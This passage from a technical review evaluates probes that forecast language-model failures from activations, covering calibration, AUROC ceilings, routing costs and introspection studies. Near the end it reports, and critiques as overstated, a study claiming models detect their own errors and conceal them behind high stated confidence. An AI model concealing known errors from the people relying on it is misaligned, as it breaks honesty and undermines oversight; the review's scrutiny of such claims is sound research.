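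The AUROC did not fall on MATH. About four fifths of the fall in the average AUROC comes from AIME 2025, where GPT-OSS failed only 2 of the 30 problems at the high setting. The AUROC there is computed from 56 pairs of a failure and a success, and with so few pairs, the AUROC of a probe that guessed at random would have a standard error of about 0.21. There was also no steady fall for probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on MATH and tested on AIME, which had AUROCs of 0.611, 0.504 and 0.679 at the three settings.

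The same two failures affect another of their conclusions. A small neural network trained on the activations averaged an AUROC of 0.76 at the high setting, against 0.64 for the linear probe. They took this as a sign that the information was still there but had become harder for a linear probe to use. The network did much better than the linear probe on AIME (0.858 against 0.375) but worse on MATH (0.823 against 0.855) and GSM8K (0.610 against 0.680).

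AMC, which is not part of the average, provides better evidence for the claim. AUROC fell by 0.10 across 2,975 problems, far more than chance would produce. On GSM8K, the fall was only about twice its standard error.

Even on AMC, the fall in AUROC may have come from having fewer failures to train the probe on. The AMC probes had only 640 training problems. If accuracy on those was similar to accuracy on the test problems, the training data included about 250 failures at the low setting and about 100 at the high one. The MATH probe would still have had nearly 500 at the high setting, and its AUROC held up. Training on the same number of failures at each setting would test this explanation.

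The probe's correlation with success rates on AMC also fell with longer reasoning, from 0.58 to 0.40, a drop of 31%. The correlations for TF-IDF and length fell further, by 40% and 37%. Both depend only on the problem's text, which doesn't change with the reasoning setting, so their correlations must have fallen because the success rates themselves became harder to predict, not because the activations changed.

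Rollout noise could explain part of the drop. With five rollouts, a fall in r from 0.4 to 0.2 would lower the highest possible correlation from 0.88 to 0.75. That would turn a correlation of 0.58 into 0.49, about half the observed drop. To explain all of it, r would have to fall to about 0.1. These values of r are illustrative. Longer reasoning could instead raise r if the remaining failures were concentrated on a few problems that the model almost always gets wrong.

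Ties lower rank correlation too. With five rollouts, a success rate can take only six values, and a stronger model will pass all five on more problems. Even if a probe gave every problem a different forecast and never ranked a problem above one with a higher observed success rate, its rank correlation could be at most 0.97 if 40% of problems had a perfect score, and at most 0.81 if 70% did.

An evaluator who had the number of successes out of five for every AMC problem at every setting could check how much of the drop is noise. They could estimate r for each setting, divide each correlation by its ceiling and see whether the probe still gets worse. Lugoloobi and colleagues have made their code public, so another team could also repeat the experiment with 50 rollouts per problem. The ceilings would then be 0.99 for an r of 0.4 and 0.96 for an r of 0.2, so noise could explain little of any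 drop.

Lugoloobi and colleagues offer a different explanation. GPT-OSS writes longer reasoning on problems that humans find hard, even when it can solve them, and this tendency gets stronger at higher settings. But the length of the reasoning doesn't show whether the activations at the end of the prompt contain less information about success.

### Calibration and routing

Neither AUROC nor rank correlation measures calibration. Lugoloobi and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to turn scores into probabilities, but they reported no Brier score or calibration error.

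Their main application depends on the size of the forecasts. For each problem, the router picks the model with the highest value of

forecast success − λ × cost

where λ sets how much cost matters. If one model's forecasts were all too high, the router would choose it too often, even if they ranked the problems perfectly.

On MATH, the router could reach 91.7% accuracy for $10.35, compared with 92.0% for $40.00 when GPT-OSS answered everything at the high setting. But GPT-OSS at the medium setting got 91.4% for $11.78 with no router, so most of the saving was available without any forecasts.

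In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) tested ranking and calibration. They translated 3,000 MATH problems into nine languages, ran each version five times on eight model configurations, and trained ridge regression to predict the success rates. They scored the forecasts against individual rollouts.

For the model Qwen3-4B, a probe trained on English problems had an average AUROC of 0.729 in the other nine languages, close to the 0.758 of probes trained in each language. Its ECE was 0.125, about four times the 0.031 of the other probes, so an evaluator who looked only at AUROC would have missed how much worse its calibration was.

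The damage affected routing. With English-trained probes, the router had a test success rate of 80.8% at the setting that performed best on validation data. Paganelli and colleagues then recalibrated each model's forecasts without changing their order, which raised the rate to 85.0%. Always using the strongest model gave 85.9%.

Their results also include another comparison of GPT-OSS at the low and high settings. The figures are averages over the nine languages, with each probe tested in the language it was trained in.

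| Setting | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.721 | 0.029 | 0.172 | 0.194 |
| High | 0.690 | 0.033 | 0.112 | 0.120 |

The constant forecast is the model's average success rate in each language. The probe's Brier score is much better at the high setting, mainly because failures are rarer. Its advantage over the constant forecast shrinks from about 12% to 7%. Calibration hardly changes, so the drop comes from lower resolution. This agrees with the direction of the claim about longer reasoning, but the highest possible skill also depends on r and may have fallen too.

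### Final outcomes and rollout rates as training labels

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, as the models reasoned about hard mathematics problems. They trained some probes on single outcomes and others on rollout rates, from which an evaluator might expect a probe to learn more.

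They collected 144,000 attempts from each model and divided the reasoning into steps of at least 400 tokens. For each wrong attempt, they restarted the model from the beginning and from about every second step, usually eight times, and counted how often it reached the right answer. The success rates separate three kinds of failure:

- **Capability gap:** the success rate is 10% or lower from the start and never rises above that.
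- **Lost partway:** the model could still succeed at first, but after some step the rate stays at 10% or lower.
- **Near miss:** the rate is still above 10% at the last step tested, although this attempt ended wrong.

The outcome-trained probe learned from the final result of each attempt, used as the label for every step. The rate-trained probe learned from the final result for correct attempts and from the rollout rates for incorrect ones. Both probes read the same two layers.

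The outcome-trained probe was slightly better than the rate-trained probe at separating right attempts from wrong ones. Its AUROC was about 0.025 higher, at 0.814 for the smaller model and 0.809 for the larger. A text baseline, which used features such as how often the model checked its work, reached 0.778 and 0.773.

The two probes ranked the failures in opposite orders. For the larger model, the outcome-trained probe gave an attempt lost partway a higher chance of success than a near miss 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the rate-trained probe. The outcome-trained probe also gave at least a 50% chance of success to 81% of the attempts lost partway and 47% of the near misses. Its overall ECE was only 0.024 because wrong attempts made up less than a fifth of the total. As with the stable wrong answers on MMLU, the probe may partly be responding to how settled the model is on an answer.

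The experiment doesn't show that the labels caused the reversal, because the probes differed in other ways. The rate-trained probe had access to later steps when it scored an earlier one, and its training used different weights and ran for a different length of time. Subhnil and colleagues say that training the outcome probe's design on the rate-trained probe's labels could help isolate the labels' effect, but they did not run that test. The definitions also favour the rate-trained probe, because a near miss must have a higher rate at the last step tested than an attempt lost partway.

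The rate-trained probe's labels also mix two targets, an attempt's final result and its rollout rate. Suppose the model succeeds half the time from a certain step. The half of the attempts that end right get a label of 1, and the half that end wrong get their rollout rate, about 0.5. The average label is about 0.75, although the true chance of success is 0.5. Using either target for every attempt would give an average of about 0.5.

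Another comparison tested whether probes could find the step where an attempt was lost. A probe trained on rates came within two steps of it 36% of the time, and one trained on final outcomes did so 30% of the time. When the researchers added statistics about the model's next-token probabilities, both scored 34%. Training on rates had a clear advantage in only one of five training runs without the added statistics and in none with them. A rule that used only the length of the reasoning scored 48%.

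Subhnil and colleagues also concluded that training on rates did not produce accurate forecasts of success rates for individual steps. For the smaller model, the probe's average absolute error was 0.123, compared with 0.104 for always forecasting zero. But absolute error favors forecasts near the median, and many of these rates were zero. Suppose a probe can't distinguish between steps in a group where 60% have a rate of 0 and 40% have a rate of 0.25. The correct forecast for the group is its average rate, 0.1. That forecast has a larger absolute error than a forecast of zero (0.12 versus 0.10) but a smaller squared error (0.015 versus 0.025). Squared error on the real steps would be a fairer test.

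The rollout rates also combine two decoding policies, because each set includes one greedy continuation. If sampled continuations succeed 30% of the time, the expected success rate over eight rollouts is 0.26 when the greedy one fails and 0.39 when it succeeds. An evaluator who wants the failure rate under sampling should leave out the greedy result.

### One attempt per task

The model in Di Cicco's code study passed 40.1% of the 444 LiveCodeBench programming tasks with one attempt at each. The probe had an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. Removing the part of each activation that a linear fit on prompt length could predict lowered the probe's AUROC to 0.842, so the probe was mostly using information other than prompt length.

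The wording of the tasks could still explain much of the result. Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes on LiveCodeBench to predict whether at least one of five attempts passed. The probes had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.90 for two Qwen coding models, but a TF-IDF baseline on the task text reached 0.86 and 0.84. For a DeepSeek model, TF-IDF did slightly better than the probe (0.83 against 0.81). Running the same baseline on Di Cicco's tasks would show how much the activations add beyond the text.

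An earlier version of the code study shows how much the decoding policy can matter. That version, *Code Correctness Signals in LLM Hidden States* (Di Cicco, 2026), reported an AUROC of 0.931 for the probe and 0.754 for a length baseline, and the model passed only 15.8% of the tasks. The model could write at most 768 tokens per attempt, and at least 138 of its 374 failures reached that limit. On those tasks, the probe may have predicted that the program would be too long rather than that the model could not solve the problem.

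The AUROC of 0.881 suggests that failure rates differ widely between tasks, since it is above the ceiling of 0.83 for rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. But one attempt per task isn't enough to determine the actual ceiling. If repeated attempts would give mixed results on many tasks, 0.881 could be close to the best possible score.

In similar work, models often pass a task on some attempts and fail it on others. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, analysed data in which two models each attempted 500 programming tasks ten times. One model had both passes and failures on 41% of the tasks, and the other on 35%.

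A forecast of each task's failure rate can help someone decide which tasks to give more computing time, but not which attempts to stop. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated that stopping attempts early would be worthwhile only if the AUROC within tasks reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Existing monitors that use the early part of an attempt reached 0.50 to 0.55.

Di Cicco's probe reads only the prompt, so it can help only with choices between tasks. Even for those, a single attempt can't distinguish a task that always fails, which needs a stronger model, from one that fails half the time, which may only need another try. In the earlier version, Di Cicco showed the model its failed program and the error message, and 36.4% of the second attempts passed. That prompt contained new information, so the result doesn't measure how often the original prompt fails. Running the original prompt a second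 time on all 444 tasks would show how much the failure rates vary and give an estimate of r.

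## Deciding what the scores show about self-knowledge

Researchers often describe a successful failure probe as evidence that a language model knows when it will be wrong. That description covers at least four claims, and each needs its own target and score.

| Claim about the activations | Target | Score |
|---|---|---|
| They distinguish prompts the model tends to fail from prompts it tends to pass | One outcome per prompt is enough | Resolution on new prompts, or AUROC compared with its ceiling |
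| They indicate how often the model will fail on each prompt | Failure frequencies from at least two rollouts per prompt | Squared error minus rollout noise, compared with Var(q) |
| They indicate that a particular answer is wrong | The outcome of each rollout, with a probe that reads at least part of the answer | AUROC among rollouts of the same prompt |
| They hold information about this model, beyond how hard the question is for any model | Any of the above | Improvement over forecasts from the text, human difficulty and other models' activations |

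Probe B separates the hardest of the 1,000 invented prompts from the rest, which supports only the claim that activations distinguish prompts. It gives the same forecast to the other two groups, so it does not indicate how often the model will fail on each prompt. It reads only the prompt, so it can't show anything about individual answers. If its forecasts merely matched each benchmark's average failure rate, they would not be evidence about this model in particular.

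Rescaling removes all of probe C's error, so the activations contain the exact failure rates even though the forecasts differ from them. An evaluator who wants to know what the activations contain should rescale the forecasts on held-out prompts before measuring error.

### Calibration produced by fitting

Calibration is missing from the table because a probe can be calibrated without learning anything from the activations. Logistic regression chooses its weights, and an intercept that it adds to the weighted sum, to minimise the logarithmic loss on the training prompts. The slope of that loss with respect to the intercept is Σ(p − y). The slope is zero at the minimum, so

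Σp = Σy

The average forecast therefore equals the average failure rate of the training prompts, whatever the activations contain. This remains true if training penalises large weights, as long as the penalty excludes the intercept. Ridge regression has the same property.

If someone replaced the activations for the invented prompts with random numbers, a heavily penalised probe would forecast about 0.38 for every prompt. On new prompts from the same source, its ECE and resolution would both be close to 0.

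Fitting can also ruin the calibration of an informative probe. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) trained a linear probe, which they call a confidence score head, on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's last hidden state after it had answered a question. They compared the probe with several other scores on 10,705 answers, 81% of which were right. Nearly all the questions came from SQuAD, a reading test whose passages contain the answers. The scores in the table are forecasts of success.

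| Confidence score | ECE | REL | RES | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained head | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.134 | 0.10 |
| Model's rating of its answer in a separate call | 0.07 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
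| Always the average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The head had the highest resolution but a much larger calibration error than the model's own ratings. Before rescaling, its Brier score was no better than that of a constant forecast.

Alves and Vermeersch traced the miscalibration to two choices in training. About 75% of the training answers were right, so they gave each right answer a third of the weight of a wrong one, a common way to balance two classes. With those weights, an answer with a 75% chance of being right should get a forecast of only 50%. They also graded training answers against one reference per question, but validation questions often had several, so more validation answers counted as right. Grading the validation answers against a single reference cut REL from 0.07 to 0.03. Neither choice changed the language model or its activations.

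An evaluator can find out how much of a probe's performance comes from the activations by rescaling the probe's forecasts on some held-out prompts and measuring the resolution on others. Alves and Vermeersch used Platt scaling with tenfold cross-validation on the validation answers. The head's REL fell to 0.0001, and its AUROC stayed at 0.88. The confidence stated with each answer was still hardly better than a constant forecast, because it had little resolution to begin with.

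The evaluator should then apply the rescaled forecasts to a new task without refitting them. A constant forecast of 0.38 becomes miscalibrated when the average failure rate changes. On a task where the model fails 70% of the time, the forecast's REL would be 0.32², or about 0.10. If a probe stays calibrated on a task with a very different failure rate, fitting alone cannot explain its calibration. Xi and colleagues' trivia probe stayed calibrated on EntityQuestions but not on MATH-500, where only its ranking transferred.

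Alves and Vermeersch tested transfer on six other question-answering datasets. The head's AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.83, but among answers it scored above 0.5, the share that were right fell from 95% to 88%. The model also answered fewer of these questions correctly (65%, down from 81%), and the data do not show how much of the drop from 95% to 88% comes from the harder questions and how much from a shift in the scores.

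### When the scale matters as much as the ranking

An engineer may not care whether calibration comes from the activations or the fitting. If a system uses a forecast to decide whether to answer, ask a person or call another model, a forecast on the wrong scale leads to wrong decisions.

Suppose a wrong answer costs five times as much as having a person review the prompt. The system should then answer only when the chance of failure is below 0.2. The table shows the results for the 1,000 invented prompts, taking the cost of one review as the unit and assuming that reviewers make no mistakes.

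| Probe | Prompts answered | Failures among them | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 50 | 500 | 750 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Probe C ranks the prompts as well as probe A, but its lowest forecast is 0.3, so the system sends everything to review. Probe B is perfectly calibrated, but its cost is the same as probe C's because it cannot separate the easiest prompts from the middle group. Rescaling would reduce probe C's cost to 750 but would not reduce probe B's.

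The engineer could also leave probe C's forecasts alone and raise the threshold. Alves and Vermeersch set their thresholds this way, choosing the lowest one at which 95% of the accepted answers were right. With the head's score, they could accept 62% of all answers, compared with at most 23% with any other score, even though the head had one of the worst calibration errors before rescaling. When they chose new thresholds on the six new datasets, they could accept 21% with the head's score and at most 0.4% with any other.

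Choosing a threshold this way requires graded answers from the intended task. Without them, the engineer has to rely on the forecasts' numerical values. A router that compares forecasts for several models also needs them all on the same scale, as Paganelli and colleagues' multilingual experiment showed. Calibration on the intended task is therefore essential for showing that a forecast is safe to act on, though it is only weak evidence about what the model's activations contain.

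### A direction learned from trivia

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested whether a signal learned from trivia questions would predict success on other subjects. They used six open Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded the activations at the end of each question, then drew a line through the average for questions the model got right and the average for those it got wrong. They chose the layer using 10,000 TriviaQA questions, which they excluded from the later tests.

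They compared this direction with two baselines. One was a classifier they trained on the same trivia results, using only a numerical summary of each question's text from a separate OpenAI model. The other was the confidence each model stated when asked. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the six models.

| Test questions | Direction | Text baseline | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
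| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA, the text baseline beat the direction for five of the six models. An evaluator who tested only on trivia would have had little reason to think the activations added anything. On cities, people and arithmetic, the direction kept its accuracy much better than the text baseline did, but it was not always the best predictor. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, stated confidence did best on arithmetic (0.913, against 0.835 for the direction).

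The direction learned from trivia barely predicted success on GSM8K's math word problems, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60. Training on more trivia questions did not help. Directions trained on the smaller datasets were mostly orthogonal to one another, and some did not transfer, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that these directions captured cues specific to each dataset. The activations may still contain information about success on word problems in a form that the trivia direction does not detect.

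These results support the claim that activations distinguish questions a model will get right from those it will get wrong. They do not test calibration, because the researchers chose not to convert the scores to probabilities. AUROC would be the same even if every city question had a much higher score than a trivia question with the same chance of success. Fitting a logistic curve to the trivia scores and applying it unchanged to the city questions would show whether the scale transfers.

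The results also don't show how often a model would fail over repeated attempts, or whether the activations distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, because each model answered each question only once, at temperature 0. Answers of "I don't know" counted as wrong and clustered at the low end of the direction, so some of the direction's success may come from predicting when a model will decline to answer.

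### Whether the information concerns this model

The text baseline is not enough to establish Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' conclusion that the activations contain a signal of the model's own competence that is missing from the question's text. It differed from the probe in both input and fitting method, so either could explain why it transferred less well. The activations might also reflect how famous a city or person is, which would help predict any model's success.

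Human difficulty scores and simple facts about a question are further baselines. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes predicted GPT-OSS's failures better than human difficulty did at all three reasoning settings. Bulut's baseline for two small models on mathematics problems combined the human difficulty level, the topic and a few counts from the text, such as the number of digits and operators. It had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC to 0.85, but with only 17 test problems, the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.05 to 0.17.

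A stricter test is to train the same kind of probe on a different model's activations. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, did this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each probe used one model's activations at the end of a question to predict whether that model or another one would answer correctly. On full test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over another model's. Gemma's had a small advantage on factual questions, but they were also usually the best at predicting the other models' results, so they may be more informative about questions in general.

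*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result for large models trained to predict correctness from questions and answers. Qwen2.5-72B predicted both models' results better than Llama3-70B did. Kadavath and colleagues found only a slight advantage for self-prediction in their earlier P(IK) experiments.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models obscured a real advantage for probes of a model's own activations. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that detected when one would succeed could usually predict the other's success too. The team therefore rescored the same probes using only questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had an advantage in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was small, at 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC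 after they added a 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison, and there was no advantage on the MATH dataset.

Selecting questions on which the two models disagree puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. If it detects that its own model will succeed, it predicts the wrong outcome on every question in the set. The gap between the probes' scores is still evidence that the activations contain something specific to each model, because a probe that detected only general difficulty would do equally well with either model's activations. But the gap overstates what an evaluator would gain by using the model's own activations on ordinary questions, where a probe of another model provides most of the forecasting skill.

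### Whether the information concerns this answer

The word "error" can refer to several targets, and a probe that detects a mistake in the input may still fail to predict whether the model will answer wrongly. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compares runs of three small models with and without an inserted error. Probes detected the error almost perfectly, with AUROCs from 0.985 to 0.994, but were near chance, at 0.49 to 0.53, when predicting whether it would turn a right final answer into a wrong one.

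Ranking answers to the same prompt directly tests whether activations contain information about individual answers, and Xi and colleagues' within-question AUROCs of 0.650 and 0.637 are modest evidence that they do. A probe trained across many prompts may miss some of this information, so Bulut subtracted each problem's average activation from all the attempts at it and trained a new probe on the remainder. The new probe's within-problem AUROC was 0.490 after four tokens and 0.556 after 32, so the original probe had missed a little information.

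When Bulut trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems, most of the early signal came from 3 of them. In two of those, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones. The model sometimes answered without reasoning, and the probes may have detected that the model was about to do so.

### Information a model contains, uses or reports

A probe shows that someone with labelled examples can extract information from a model's activations. The model may never use that information and may be unable to report it.

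In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe could extract from a model's activations with what the model could report. They gave the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model nine numbered sentences and added a large artificial signal to its activations for one of them. They asked the model which sentence had the added signal, and trained a linear probe to answer the same question from the activations. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

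| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, a probe could read the information almost perfectly, but the model's answers were no better than guesses. The comparison favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled examples while the model had none. The model's score also depended on the layer where Rubin and colleagues added the signal. When they used layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model was right only 37.7% of the time. A poor report under one set of conditions is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot report something at all.

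The probe also did better than chance on a network with random weights, at 37.2% accuracy. An evaluator can use the same control for a failure probe by training a second probe on the activations of an untrained copy of the model. If the second probe predicts failures nearly as well, the original probe's success comes from the wording of the prompts, not from anything the model has learned. The experiment used an artificial disturbance rather than the model's own mistakes, so it cannot show how well models report their likely failures.

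A model's stated confidence may also reflect whether it will commit to an answer more than whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models for an answer and a confidence rating, then had them choose whether to submit the answer or abstain. In nearly every test, the rating predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness. For the non-reasoning models, the probabilities they gave to the answer options predicted correctness better than their stated confidence did, so these models had more information about correctness than they reported.

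The wording of the request matters too. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate their effort and ability as well as their confidence after each task. Ratings of effort or ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. *Beyond Confidence* does not claim that the ratings come from introspection.

To show that a model uses information, researchers have to change its activations and see whether its behaviour changes. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers pushed the activations of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model towards high or low confidence. It abstained on 66.5% of questions at the low extreme and 7.0% at the high one. This is strong evidence that the push affects abstention, but weaker evidence that the model uses an estimate of its own accuracy. The researchers defined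 the direction of the push partly by the model's confidence in the option to abstain, so the push could change that option's probability directly.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that a probe could detect a model's errors, but that steering the model with the same signal did not improve its reasoning. The probe predicted a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.95. The model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 on wrong answers and 4.87 on right ones. Pushing the activations away from the error direction changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points, with no steady improvement.

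Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their errors and conceal them, but their evidence supports a weaker conclusion. The main test had one answer per problem, so much of the AUROC could come from recognising hard problems. They also sampled five answers to each of 50 problems and found higher error scores for wrong answers than for right ones to the same problem, but only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong answers. A gap between a trained probe and the model's stated rating does not show concealment, because the model may be unable to turn the signal the probe detects into a rating.

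### What an evaluation should publish

- The model version, decoding policy and grading rules, and the layer and token that the probe reads, with the number of alternatives the researchers tried.
- The forecast and outcome for every rollout, labelled by prompt, so that others can calculate any of the scores.
- The Brier score next to that of a constant forecast, with REL, RES and UNC before and after rescaling on held-out prompts, and intervals from resampling whole prompts.
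- Any class weights or other training choices that affect the scale of the forecasts.
- The noise-corrected error against failure rates, with the number of rollouts per prompt and the estimated Var(q).
- For a probe that reads any of the answer, the AUROC within prompts, the number of prompts with mixed results and the method of averaging. Zhou and colleagues weight every question equally, while Bulut gave more weight to problems with more failures.
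- The same scores for forecasts from the text, human difficulty and another model's activations, on the same prompts.
- Results on at least one new task with a different average failure rate, without refitting.
- For any claim that the model uses or reports the information, an experiment that changes the activations or a comparison with the model's own statements.
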